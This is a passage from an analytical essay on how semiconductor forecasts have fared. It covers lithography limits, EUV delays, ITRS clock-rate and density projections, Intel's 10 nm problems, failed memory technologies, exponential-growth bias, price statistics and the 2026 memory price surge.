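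Printing a layer in several passes, called multiple patterning, is expensive. Brueck estimated that printing a layer twice would cost two to three times as much as printing it once, and the two patterns have to line up to within about a nanometre. Chipmakers still relied on it for years. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es explain in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* that the growing number of masks and exposures eventually led the industry to use light with a much shorter wavelength.

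EUV arrived much later than its backers had planned. It prints much finer lines in one exposure than immersion machines do, even though its aperture of 0.33 is only a quarter of theirs. Every material absorbs EUV light strongly, so the machines use mirrors instead of lenses. The latest ones raise the aperture to 0.55, which allows features 1.7 times smaller in a single exposure, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, reports the first delivery of a model for volume production in July 2025. The older EUV machines can also produce these features by exposing each layer more than once, so chipmakers again have to choose between a better machine and more exposures.

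The people who bet on X-rays were closer to being right than they seem. The 1991 AIP article describes a Bell Labs experiment that used mirrors to project an image with X-rays, over an area just 50 µm across. X-ray mirrors worked best at a wavelength of around 13 nm. The researchers acknowledged that much of what they needed was beyond the technology of the day, but their method was essentially what is now called EUV lithography. X-rays did replace light at the leading edge, about thirty years late and in a form that few of the investors had backed.

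EUV machines have not replaced optical lithography. Chipmakers use EUV for the finest layers and longer-wavelength ultraviolet light for many of the others, and ASML still calls its immersion machines "the workhorses of the industry".

### When is a limit argument sound?

Engineers do not always find a way around a limit. Adner and Kapoor examined ten contests between an established lithography machine and a new one from 1972 to 2009, which were all the cases in which the new machine reached the market. In six of them, the established machine had little room left for improvement. Their measure counts only improvements that manufacturers made, so a machine may appear to have reached its limit when its makers had simply moved on. But the mirror-based scanners of the 1970s really were stuck at an aperture of about 0.167, and steppers outsold them within five years, so anyone who had predicted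 the end of those scanners would have been right.

Several limits on individual components also held. No manufacturer ever got 157 nm lithography into regular production. Brueck hoped that a liquid with a higher refractive index than water would raise the numerical aperture further, but ASML's immersion machines still use water and have a numerical aperture of 1.35.

The most reliable number in the old calculation was the one most closely tied to the properties of matter. This was the shortest usable wavelength, 240 nm, which depended on what lamps, lenses and resists could do. For light that passes through lenses, it fell by only a fifth, to 193 nm. The figure for the aperture was based on a particular design and a factory's margin for error, and it rose eightfold. The value of k1 described the practice of the time, and it fell by three quarters.

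A sound version of the argument would therefore use the best value that physics allows for every number, and say exactly which method it applies to. For example, a single exposure with 193 nm light through water can't print a half-pitch below about

0.25 × 193 / 1.44 ≈ 34 nm

A physicist could have worked out this limit in 1977, and it still holds, but it applies only to a single exposure at a given wavelength. To predict a limit on chips, a forecaster would have to rule out every other way of making the same pattern, which is much harder to defend. Specialists in the 1970s did consider X-rays and electron beams, but they treated the optical machine itself as fully developed.

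Cost also sets a limit, and it is usually reached first. *Limits of Lithography* (2001), a paper from Bell Labs, argues that optical lithography survived because extending it had always been cheaper than replacing it. Forecasting its end therefore required estimating the cost of its replacement. At the 1997 meeting on the five successors, projections ranged from $50 per chip layer for ion beams to over $160 for writing with electron beams. Ultraviolet light cost less than $25 per layer.

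## When have forecasters expected too much?

The 2005 edition of the industry's roadmap put the clock rate of a fast processor at 5.2 GHz in 2005, 15 GHz in 2010 and 73 GHz in 2020. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 GHz in 2005 and at 5.3 GHz in 2020. The forecast for 2020 was about 14 times the actual speed, and the figure for 2005 was already too high when the roadmap came out.

### Clock rates

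Intel made similar mistakes. Soon after launching the Pentium 4 in 2000, the company forecast processors with 400 million transistors running at 10 GHz by 2005, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. In June 2001 it said it would be able to build processors with a billion transistors, running at nearly 20 GHz on less than one volt, in about 2007 (Intel, 2001). By December the projection was 20 to 25 GHz, according to Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001).

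The transistor forecasts were much more accurate. The Pentium D of 2005 had 230 million transistors, a little over half the number forecast. Intel passed a billion in 2006, a year early, with a version of its Itanium server processor. In eWeek's *Intel Looks to 1 Billion-Transistor Chip*, the Intel engineer John Crawford had correctly called a four-core chip of that size "eminently doable".

In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast 30 GHz processors with 10 billion transistors by 2010. According to Semiconductor Engineering, clock rates had been doubling nearly every 18 months for about 15 years. At that pace they would have risen from 2.4 GHz that spring to almost 100 GHz by 2010, so Gelsinger was already allowing for a slowdown. His forecast was still about eight times too high for clock rate and about four times too high for transistors, since Intel's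 largest processor of 2010 had 2.3 billion.

The roadmap committee was more cautious than Intel at first, then became more optimistic. The table shows the clock rates, in GHz, that successive ITRS editions gave for each of four years.

| Edition | 2007 | 2010 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 28.8 | – |
| 2003 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 39.7 | – |
| 2005 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 39.7 | 73.1 |
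| 2007 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Fastest Intel desktop chip | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

IBM's server and mainframe processors were somewhat faster, at 4.7 GHz in 2007 and 5.2 GHz in 2010, but their clock speeds stalled too. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) repeats the 2003 edition's figures for every year that both cover, although Intel had cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004.

The committee had foreseen one limit on clock rates. A processor splits its work into stages, each of which must finish within one clock cycle. Kahng explained in 2002 that clock rates had doubled with each node because transistors became 1.4 times as fast and designers cut the number of gates in each stage by a factor of 1.4. Designers were running out of gates to cut, since a stage needs a minimum number to do anything useful. The committee therefore stopped forecasting a doubling with each node, but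 it still expected clock rates to rise with transistor speed, by about 17% a year.

That left the problem of heat. Under Dennard scaling, voltage has to fall as transistors shrink. The 2001 edition had it falling to 0.4 volts in 2016, but the ITRS tables of 2003 raised the figure for that year to 0.8. Since power is proportional to the clock rate times the square of the voltage, this should have lowered the clock forecast. The committee raised it instead. For the same capacitance, the two changes multiply the power by

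(0.8 / 0.4)² × (39.7 / 28.8) ≈ 5.5

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. The current it delivers depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so lowering the supply voltage without losing speed means lowering the threshold too. But even below the threshold, a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to get through. Shrinking the transistor does not change that energy, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volts that the threshold falls.

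Kahng's slides show that the 2001 plan required the threshold voltage of high-performance transistors to fall from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 in 2016. Leakage per micrometre of transistor width would rise a thousandfold, from 0.01 to 10 microamperes. In 2001 such a transistor passed about 90,000 times as much current when on as when off, and by 2016 it would pass only about 150 times as much. At 0.4 volts, a billion of the 2016 transistors, each a tenth of a micrometre wide, would consume 400 watts while switched off.

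Kahng warned about this leakage, and the plan was to use the leakiest transistors only where speed mattered most. So the experts knew about the problem years in advance, but they seem to have assumed that engineers would solve it, as engineers had solved most earlier problems.

The insulator under the gate had become only a few atoms thick, so current leaked through it too. Intel's new gate materials of 2007 greatly reduced this second leak but did not stop electrons from crossing the channel. Intel's *60 Years of Continued Transistor Shrinkage, Innovation* (2007), which announced the materials, still described heat and leakage as "critical barriers" to smaller transistors. Variation between chips added to the problem. Naffziger (2006) showed that chips' fastest clock rates differed by a factor of 1.25 and their leakage by a factor of more than three.

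With the voltage stuck at around one volt, even a constant clock rate makes a chip hotter. In the formula for Dennard scaling, the terms for clock rate and voltage are then both 1:

κ² × (1/κ) × 1 × 1 = κ

Heat per unit area rises 1.4-fold with each generation if all the gates keep switching at the same rate. This is why clock rates almost completely stopped rising, instead of just rising more slowly. Designers used the additional transistors to add processor cores.

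The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) finally cut its forecast for the growth of clock rates to 8% a year, to keep chips within about 200 watts. The clock rate it forecast for 2020 was still more than twice the actual rate.

These figures can be judged as predictions, even if they were also meant as targets to show suppliers what the industry would need. The foreword to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) states that the document "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry". Kahng himself listed "requirement" against "prediction" as one of the tensions in the roadmap, but a target can't explain a figure of 5.2 GHz for the year of publication.

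### EUV arrived about twelve years late

Donis Flagello of Nikon, which makes optical lithography machines, recalled in a 2016 talk that the industry had expected to use EUV in volume production for the 45 nm generation. In *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, he called such forecasting "a fool's errand". Intel began selling 45 nm chips in 2007, but printed them with 193 nm light. EUV entered volume production only around 2019, for the generation the industry called 7 nm.

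The main cause of the delay was the light source. No lamp or laser produces enough light at 13.5 nm, so the machines make it from tin. A generator releases about 50,000 molten droplets a second, each thinner than a hair. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. A laser of more than 20 kilowatts yields only about 250 watts of usable light.

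Most of that light never reaches the wafer. Each mirror in the machine reflects at most about 70% of it, and the light has to bounce off about eleven surfaces, including the mask:

0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02

When an extreme ultraviolet light source produces 250 watts, about 5 reach the wafer. The resist needs a certain amount of energy per area, so a weak source makes exposure slow. The sources in customers' first machines delivered roughly 10 watts around 2011, enough for a few wafers an hour, far fewer than optical machines exposed twenty years earlier. Raising the power was hard because the laser had to hit every tin droplet precisely, and the debris coated the mirror that collected the light. ASML bought Cymer, which developed the source, in 2013, and reached 250 watts in 2017. At that power, a machine could expose about 125 wafers an hour.

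EUV had difficulties beyond its light source. In 2016 Flagello still saw "many more technical issues", though he worked for a competitor and had reason to emphasise them. Unlike most other late technologies, EUV eventually did what its backers had promised.

### Intel's 10 nm process

The delay to EUV contributed to Intel's 10 nm processors reaching volume production three years late. Intel had planned to sell the first of them, code-named Cannonlake, in 2016. In 2015 it announced another 14 nm product for 2016 instead, as Hackaday reported, and moved 10 nm to the second half of 2017. In 2018 it shipped a single 10 nm laptop processor in small numbers, with the built-in graphics disabled. Volume production began in 2019, and desktop processors followed in 2021.

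Intel had tried to do too much in one step. It wanted a density 2.7 times that of its 14 nm process, instead of the usual doubling, and had to achieve this without EUV. The tightest wires were 36 nm apart, measured from the start of one to the start of the next. The best immersion machines can print lines as little as 73 nm apart in a single exposure, and doubling the number of lines reduces the spacing to 36.5 nm. Intel's target was slightly too small for this, so it had to double the lines twice. TSMC chose 40 nm for its 7 nm process, which was about as dense overall, and shipped it in volume in 2018.

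Additional steps reduce the yield, because each can ruin the chip. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, ten steps leave 90% of the chips working, and forty steps leave 67%. Brian Krzanich, then head of Intel, told investors in 2018 that some features needed five or six patterning steps. Intel had also introduced cobalt wiring and a new position for the transistors' contacts in the same process, which made it harder to find the cause of the defects.

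Hackaday took the slip as evidence that Moore's law had been "broken" for a decade. Intel's density growth did slow, to a factor of 2.7 from 2014 to 2019, or a doubling every three and a half years. But customers didn't have to wait for Intel, and many bought chips of similar density from TSMC a year earlier.

### An 8 nm half-pitch moves from 2028 to 2033

Around 2020 the IRDS, the successor to the ITRS, expected the half-pitch of a chip's finest wiring to reach 8 nm in 2028. A later edition moved the date to 2033. The current "2 nm" generation has a half-pitch of about 11 nm, according to imec. Reaching 8 nm by 2028 would have required shrinking the half-pitch by about 10% a year from late 2025, while reaching it by 2033 requires only about 4% a year.

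The IRDS's explanation is that chipmakers have less need for finer wires because they are finding other ways to save space. They can design the circuits and the manufacturing process together, move the power lines to the back of the chip, or combine several dies in one package.

This explanation is plausible, but a committee that misses its dates has an obvious interest in calling them unnecessary. ASML's shipment of its first production machine with a resolution of 8 nm in 2025 supports the explanation, since the tool exists and chipmakers are choosing how soon to use it. But the small gain in logic density at TSMC's N2 suggests that the substitutes have not made up the whole difference, so at least part of the slip must be a real slowdown.

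### Memories and wafers that never took over

The 2007 ITRS roadmap warned that SRAM and flash (memory that keeps data without power) would reach "definite limits within the next several years". It called for new technologies to replace both.

Several companies announced candidates for a new type of memory. Hewlett-Packard promoted the memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. In 2010 it and the memory maker Hynix aimed to release a product in 2013, but the product never appeared. In 2015 Intel and Micron announced 3D XPoint, which stored each bit where two wires crossed, in a material whose resistance could be changed. They promised that it would be up to 1,000 times as fast as flash, last up to 1,000 times as long, and be ten times as dense as ordinary DRAM.

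3D XPoint reached the market in 2017, but the first drives responded only about ten times as fast as flash drives, partly because the rest of the computer added delays. They also cost much more per bit. Micron gave up on the technology in 2021. Intel did the same in 2022 and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

Meanwhile, manufacturers had found a way past flash's limits. From 2013 they stacked its cells vertically, which let them stop shrinking the cells and even make them larger. They deposit dozens of layers and then etch holes through many of them at once, so another layer adds little to the cost. In 3D XPoint, each layer of cells needed its own patterning steps. Intel and Micron were therefore trying to catch up with flash while its costs kept falling faster than 3D XPoint's.

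Magnetic memory, which stores bits in the direction of a magnetic field, did better than the new memories that failed. It replaced flash in some small embedded processors, though its supporters had expected much wider use.

Larger wafers were another plan that kept moving into the future. The 2003 roadmap expected wafers 450 mm across by 2011–2012, and Allan (2010) put production at 2014–2016. Factories still use 300 mm wafers. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, but that only lowers the cost of steps that treat a whole wafer at once. At a 2014 panel that Semiconductor Engineering describes, speakers put 80% of the cost of a wafer in tools that process it area by area. If the cost of the remaining 20% stayed the same per wafer, the saving per unit of area would be

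1 − (0.8 + 0.2 / 2.25) ≈ 11%

and the industry would have had to replace most of its equipment to get it.

### Is there a pattern?

These cases suggest that people expect too much of particular techniques and too little of the industry as a whole. That is hard to test with these cases, because they were chosen because the forecasts failed, and it is easy to pick a measure afterwards that makes the industry look good. A fairer test is to check many forecasts from a single document. The 2005 ITRS edition gave figures for 2020, several of which can be compared with chips sold that year.

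| Measure | Forecast for 2020 | Actual, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 73 GHz | 5.3 GHz |
| Gate length | 6 nm | about 18 nm |
| Half-pitch of processor wiring | 14 nm | 18 nm |
| DRAM, bits per chip | 32 billion | 16 billion |
| Processor transistors per mm² | 72 million | 134 million (Apple M1) |
| Flash, bits per mm² | 2.1 billion | 5 billion or more |

Every forecast of dimensions and clock rate was too optimistic, but transistors and flash cells were more densely packed than predicted. The committee expected flash to improve through finer lines, down to a half-pitch of 13 nm, but manufacturers stacked the cells instead. Processor designers saved space around the transistors. The density result depends on the company, though. The M1 came from TSMC's 5 nm process, while Intel's desktop chips of 2020, still at 14 nm because of the delay, fell well short of 72 million.

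The DRAM forecast doesn't fit the pattern, since bits per chip is a broad measure and the forecast was still too high by a factor of two. The roadmaps of the 1990s don't fit it either, since they predicted that line widths, a narrow measure, would shrink more slowly than they did. Some forecasts of particular techniques were accurate. In 2002 Kahng expected new gate insulators to reach high-performance processors "in 2007 or beyond", and Intel introduced them in 2007.

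The gate insulators may have been on time because chipmakers had no good alternative. Most of the late or failed techniques had a competitor that did the same job: several exposures instead of EUV, more cores instead of faster clocks, stacked flash instead of 3D XPoint. Having several options makes it more likely that one will work, but any particular option is less likely to be the one that succeeds. If this is right, forecasters can apply the pattern in advance by asking what else could do the job.

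Hindsight is still a problem when judging "overall" progress, because it can affect the choice of measure. In 2001 most buyers judged processors by clock rate, and for a program that has to run one step at a time, the failure to reach 20 GHz was a real loss that more cores do not make up for. Hardly anyone then would have proposed measuring progress by 4-bit arithmetic, as someone might today. Transistor density is a safer choice because Moore's law had made it a standard measure decades earlier.

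Even there, the forecast was too low mainly because the committee cautiously assumed that density would double every three years. If it had used Moore's two-year doubling from the same starting point, it would have forecast about 410 million transistors per square millimetre for 2020, three times the density of the M1.

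## Why do expectations lag behind the industry?

The 2005 roadmap underestimated the transistor density of Apple's M1 by a factor of about two, which is a small error after fifteen years. Observers outside the industry have been much further off. For example, official US statistics showed processors getting only slightly cheaper from 2009 to 2013, although by one estimate their performance per dollar grew about 70% a year. The two errors probably have different causes.

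### People extend growth in a straight line

Exponential-growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people, mostly students, an invented pollution index for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They then asked for an intuitive estimate of the index five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the right value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and people who dealt with growth in their daily work did no better.

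Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016) found the same bias in a representative sample of Americans, even though participants earned money for accurate answers. In one question, an asset worth $100 grew by 10% in each of 20 periods. Someone who adds $10 each period gets $300, but the correct answer is $673. About a third of the sample appeared to ignore compounding altogether.

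How much would this bias matter for chips? If a quantity doubles every two years, its increase over the past year was 29% of its present value. Someone who expects the same increase every year will predict

after five years: 1 + 5 × 0.29 ≈ 2.5 (actual: 5.7)

after ten years: 1 + 10 × 0.29 ≈ 3.9 (actual: 32)

The error grows with the rate of improvement. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips grew 69% a year, which amounts to a 14-fold gain in five years, but the same method predicts only a threefold gain.

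Engineers are much less likely to mistake exponential growth for linear growth, because they plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Steady exponential growth then looks like a straight line, and extending that line gives the right answer for as long as the growth rate holds. The 2005 committee assumed too slow a growth rate for density and too fast a one for clock speed. It clearly wasn't extrapolating linearly, because that would have given about 12 million transistors per square millimetre in 2020, a sixth of its forecast.

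The bias could still affect what experts find plausible. Moore thought his own 1965 projection was "pretty wild". Similar disbelief may have led later committees to keep expecting a slowdown, but there is no direct evidence for that.

Most published charts of Moore's law use a logarithmic scale, which doesn't seem to help the public much. In *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same count of deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the linear scale answered a basic question about the curve correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one.

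### One stalled measure or company stands for the whole industry

In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019), John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on processor design, chart the speed of a single processor on a common benchmark. Speed doubled every year and a half until about 2003, but by the late 2010s doubling took about 20 years. Anyone who judged computing by that curve would have concluded that progress was nearly over.

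Part of the stall was specific to Intel, which dominated the market for desktop processors and was stuck at 14 nm for years. In July 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that new processes were coming closer to every two and a half years than every two. In May 2016 *MIT Technology Review* ran the headline "Moore's Law Is Dead. Now What?" Nvidia had announced its P100 chip a month earlier, and within nine years the chip's successors reached 118 times its 16-bit speed.

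Even single processors later improved faster than the end of the curve suggested. The peak clock rate of Intel's desktop chips rose by about 3.5% a year from 2016 to 2025, which is enough by itself to double speed in 20 years. The newer chips also do more work per cycle.

But the stalled curve did not mislead the people who knew it best. Hennessy and Patterson called their article "A New Golden Age" because they expected large gains from specialised chips, and they used Google's TPU as an example. The 2016 headline was also right about the two-year doubling.

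Relying on one measure can also make expectations too high, as clock rate did around 2001. Today an observer who follows only Nvidia's advertised 4-bit speeds will expect far more than most users will get. So this habit better explains why expectations are erratic than why they would be too low on average.

### Price statistics miss some of the gains

Economists often judge progress in chips by quality-adjusted prices. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks chip prices in its producer price index, largely by comparing the price of the same model from one period to the next. The method worked while Intel cut the prices of its older processors whenever it released better ones. In the mid-2000s, Intel began to keep each model's price nearly constant for as long as the model was on sale.

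Suppose a processor costs $300, and a year later Intel introduces one that is twice as fast for the same price. If the price of the old model falls to $150, the index falls by 50%. If the old model stays at $300 until Intel withdraws it, the index doesn't change, even though a buyer can now get twice the performance for the same money.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, instead estimated what buyers paid for a given level of performance, using benchmark scores and the prices of newly released processors. By this measure prices fell 42% a year from 2009 to 2013. The official index fell 6% a year. Over five years, the two rates give very different gains in performance per dollar:

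1 / 0.58⁵ ≈ 15

1 / 0.94⁵ ≈ 1.4

This is the best-documented case of observers underestimating chip progress, and it matters because microprocessors made up about half of US semiconductor shipments at the time. An economist who trusted the official figures would have thought chip innovation had almost stopped.

The 15-fold figure is probably a poor guide to what most buyers gained. Intel's published prices differ from what large customers pay, and a benchmark score that rises with the number of cores overstates the gain for a program that can use only one. A 15-fold gain per dollar also looks high given that the transistor count per chip grew less than sixfold in five years and clock rates hardly changed.

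Kenneth Flamm, an economist who has studied chip prices since the 1980s, argues that the slowdown was real. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) estimates that better manufacturing used to cut the cost of a transistor by 20–30% a year. Flamm then compares evidence including manufacturers' costs and quality-adjusted prices of Intel's desktop processors, and concludes that price declines slowed substantially. Cost per transistor levelled off after about 2012, which supports this conclusion.

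The two findings are compatible. The official index seems to have exaggerated a real slowdown. But it can't have misled the engineers who wrote the roadmaps, since they didn't need price indexes to see what the chips could do.

### Committees and companies have reasons to be cautious

The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) explained that its top-level targets were meant to offset its expert working groups' tendency to "become conservative".

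The way the groups worked makes such a tendency plausible. Each covered a single field, such as lithography or wiring, and had to say how the industry could meet its targets in that field. The roadmap showed a target in red if nobody knew how to manufacture it. A lithography specialist can list the unsolved problems in lithography, but can't easily count on circuit designers to reduce the need for finer lines. Henderson's account of the lithographers who mistook the limits of one machine for limits of physics fits this explanation well, as do the roadmap dates that successive committees had to bring forward.

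However, the same committees forecast 73 GHz processors and much earlier dates for 450 mm wafers than the industry could meet. They may have overcorrected in their top-level targets. Caution is also hard to distinguish from a reasonable expectation that turned out to be wrong. A committee that expects a slowdown for good reasons will look cautious if the slowdown comes ten years later than expected.

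Companies are openly cautious when they forecast revenue. The memory maker Micron reported in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that its revenue had exceeded the top of its forecast range. By summer its forecast was far higher but still too low. Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary* gives a revenue forecast of $50 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus $1 billion, but actual revenue was $54.2 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Investors punish a company for missing its forecast more than they reward it for forecasting accurately, so managers have good reason to forecast low.

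Micron also underestimated its market over longer periods, where this incentive is weaker. In December 2025 it forecast that worldwide HBM sales would reach $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than it had previously expected. At the same time it raised its investment plan for the fiscal year from $18 billion to $20 billion, and by June Quartr put the figure at about $27 billion.

Engineering promises, by contrast, tend to be too optimistic. Intel's 10 nm processors arrived three years later than it had announced, and EUV machines arrived about twelve years later than their suppliers had promised. A company must attract customers and investors before a new process works, which rewards optimism. Institutional caution therefore seems to apply to revenue and industry-wide plans, but much less to a company's own next product.

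### Outsiders see factory work late

In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they were made, identified a Bitcoin-mining chip that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made with a 7 nm-class process. SMIC had not announced the process. The United States had restricted SMIC's access to equipment for such advanced processes in December 2020, and the company had no EUV machines. The chip's seller had apparently been shipping it since July 2021, about a year before TechInsights identified it.

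A mining chip is small and simple, and many observers doubted that SMIC could make anything more demanding. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without disclosing who had made its processor. TechInsights opened one and found that SMIC had made the processor with a second, improved version of its 7 nm process. A few weeks later Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told Congress that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale".

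These chips were not entirely hidden. In early 2020 SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, had told investors that the next process would shrink logic circuits by 63% compared with the company's 14 nm process. That is a density gain of

1 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

which is the same gain Intel had sought with its 10 nm process. TSMC had already shipped 7 nm chips made without EUV in 2018. Observers had enough information to know that SMIC might succeed. What they lacked was proof that it had, and the teardowns supplied that.

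SMIC was about three years behind TSMC, so the surprise was also about who could make the chips rather than how good chips could be. The leading manufacturers conceal much less. TSMC publishes the expected density and speed of its processes years in advance because chip designers need the figures to plan their products. Secrecy therefore explains some errors about companies under sanctions, but very few of the errors about how fast the industry's best chips improve.

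Teardowns can also show that people expected too much. In 2025, press reports suggested that a new Huawei laptop contained a 5 nm processor. TechInsights examined the chip and found that it was made with SMIC's 7 nm process from two years earlier.

### Many speakers have something to sell

In September 2022, when a reporter asked about the high prices of Nvidia's new gaming cards, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that Moore's law was dead and that buyers should no longer expect chips to get cheaper. Within a week, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said at an Intel event that Moore's law was alive and well. Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, so it benefits if customers credit design for progress and blame manufacturing for high prices. Intel was asking investors and governments to pay for new factories, which would be worth far less if transistors had stopped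 shrinking.

Both statements still had some basis in fact. Wafer prices really had risen, as Huang said, and transistors did keep shrinking, as Gelsinger expected. The two men also meant different things by "Moore's law", and each chose the meaning that suited his company.

Memory makers have an interest in predicting shortages, because customers who expect a shortage will accept higher prices. In December 2025, while Micron was negotiating multi-year supply contracts, it told investors that supply would remain "substantially short of the demand for the foreseeable future". In April the research firm Gartner (2026) advised buyers to be wary of contracts with unfavourable prices that run beyond 2027, because it expected meaningful relief late that year. So far Micron has been closer to the truth. Four months after giving that advice, Gartner raised its forecast of 2027 memory revenue by 44%,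 to almost $1.1 trillion.

Commercial interests encourage both optimism and pessimism about chip progress, so they can't easily explain a general tendency to underestimate it. They do explain why prominent executives can be found supporting almost any view of Moore's law.

### Higher sales do not mean better chips

Sales forecasts have recently been far too low, but this does not by itself prove that observers underestimate chip progress. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation of chip companies that collects shipment figures, has raised its forecast for 2026 several times in eighteen months, more than doubling it. The table shows four of the forecasts.

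| Forecast for 2026, published | Total, $ billion | Memory | Logic | All chips except memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 761 | – | – | – |
| December 2025 | 975 | 295 | 391 | 681 |
| June 2026 | 1,511 | 804 | 411 | 707 |
| December 2026 | 1,803 | 1,020 | 465 | 783 |

The first figure comes from SemiMedia. The next two rows come from WSTS's own releases, *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) and *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The latest breakdown comes from the Chinese technology site IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026).

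Between December 2025 and December 2026, the forecast rose by $828 billion, and memory accounted for $725 billion of that, or 88%. The forecast for all other chips rose by only 15%, mostly because of logic chips, which include AI accelerators.

How much of the rise in memory sales is price? WSTS now expects memory revenue to be 4.45 times as high in 2026 as in 2025. In December 2025 Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more bits in 2026, for both DRAM and NAND, the main kind of flash. By June the expected growth was in the low to mid-20s for DRAM and still about 20% for NAND, according to Quartr. Taking 25% as a generous figure for all memory, revenue per bit must rise by a factor of

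4.45 / 1.25 ≈ 3.6

At 2025 prices, 25% more bits would have added about $57 billion to memory sales, but the forecast increase is about $790 billion. More than nine tenths of that increase therefore comes from higher revenue per bit.

Most of the rise in revenue per bit must come from higher prices for the same sort of memory. Revenue per bit can also rise when customers switch to more expensive kinds, such as HBM, which costs much more per bit than ordinary DRAM. But Micron put the entire HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025. Even if it tripled in 2026, it would add only $70 billion, less than a tenth of the increase in revenue.

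Gartner's forecasts are consistent with this. In April, Gartner expected DRAM prices to rise by 125% and NAND prices by 234% in 2026. With 20% more bits sold, revenue would grow by a factor of 2.7 for DRAM and 4.0 for NAND. Gartner forecast a factor of 2.9 for all memory, which is between the two. By August, Gartner (2026) had raised its memory forecast by another third, but still expected revenue from all other chips to grow by only 22%.

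In the quarter that ended around the start of September 2026, for example, Micron's unit for phones and personal computers was the company's only unit to ship less memory than before, yet the unit's operating margin rose to 88%, from 29% a year earlier, Tom's Hardware reported. The unit's costs therefore fell from 71 cents per dollar of revenue to 12. Its prices must have risen about sixfold if each bit cost Micron as much as it had a year earlier, and by less if that cost fell.

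Memory makers could not expand production quickly enough to keep prices from rising. Making one bit of HBM uses about as much manufacturing capacity as making three bits of DDR5, the ordinary memory in new computers, so shifting production to HBM reduces the total number of bits factories can make. New factory space takes years to build. Higher memory prices also make computers more expensive, so in this case rising sales partly reflect higher prices, with each dollar buying less.

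If memory prices stayed at 2025 levels, total chip sales in 2026 would be about $1.07 trillion, roughly a third more than in 2025, instead of the 127% increase that WSTS expects. That is still fast growth, but some of it may also be due to price, and it reflects how many chips people buy as well as how good the chips are.

The forecasters predicted physical output much better than its price. Micron's estimate of bit growth moved by only a few percentage points in six months, while WSTS's memory forecast nearly tripled. The main surprise of 2026 was how much buyers would pay for memory during a shortage.

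WSTS seems slow to recognise a boom. On 2 December 2025, with less than a month to go, it put that year's sales at $772 billion, 3% below the final figure of $796 billion. The latest forecast for 2026, $1.8 trillion, still depends on a very strong second half. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reports first-half sales of $702 billion, so the second half would have to reach $1.1 trillion.

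But WSTS can be equally slow to recognise a slump. In spring 2022 it forecast sales of about $680 billion for 2023. Memory prices then collapsed, and sales came to about $527 billion, 8% less than the year before. That year, AI developers were competing to buy Nvidia's H100, which was about three times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as the chip it replaced.

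## What has kept the pace up, and what has it cost?

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew about 18-fold. Anyone who extends the trend line therefore assumes that companies will keep increasing their research spending, so it is important to know why they have done so for six decades.

### A shared timetable

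A popular explanation is that Moore's law came true because people believed it. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer whom Moore credited with naming the law, said that "it's not a law of physics, it's about human belief", as quoted in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011).

Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, states this idea more precisely. Through the 1980s, a chipmaker might have earned more by introducing new generations less often, if its rivals had done the same. But each company expected its rivals to follow the timetable, so it had to follow it too.

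Suppliers also need a timetable, because a new generation of chips requires new lithography machines, resists, masks and measuring tools, and a resist that is ready two years before the machine has no buyers. From 1992 the roadmaps gave suppliers common dates. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* describes how the work was divided. Each edition looked 15 years ahead, or about five generations. Companies paid for work on the nearest two, the whole research community shared the next two, and universities and government laboratories led on the fifth. The roadmaps listed problems and deadlines but left budgets and the choice of solution to others.

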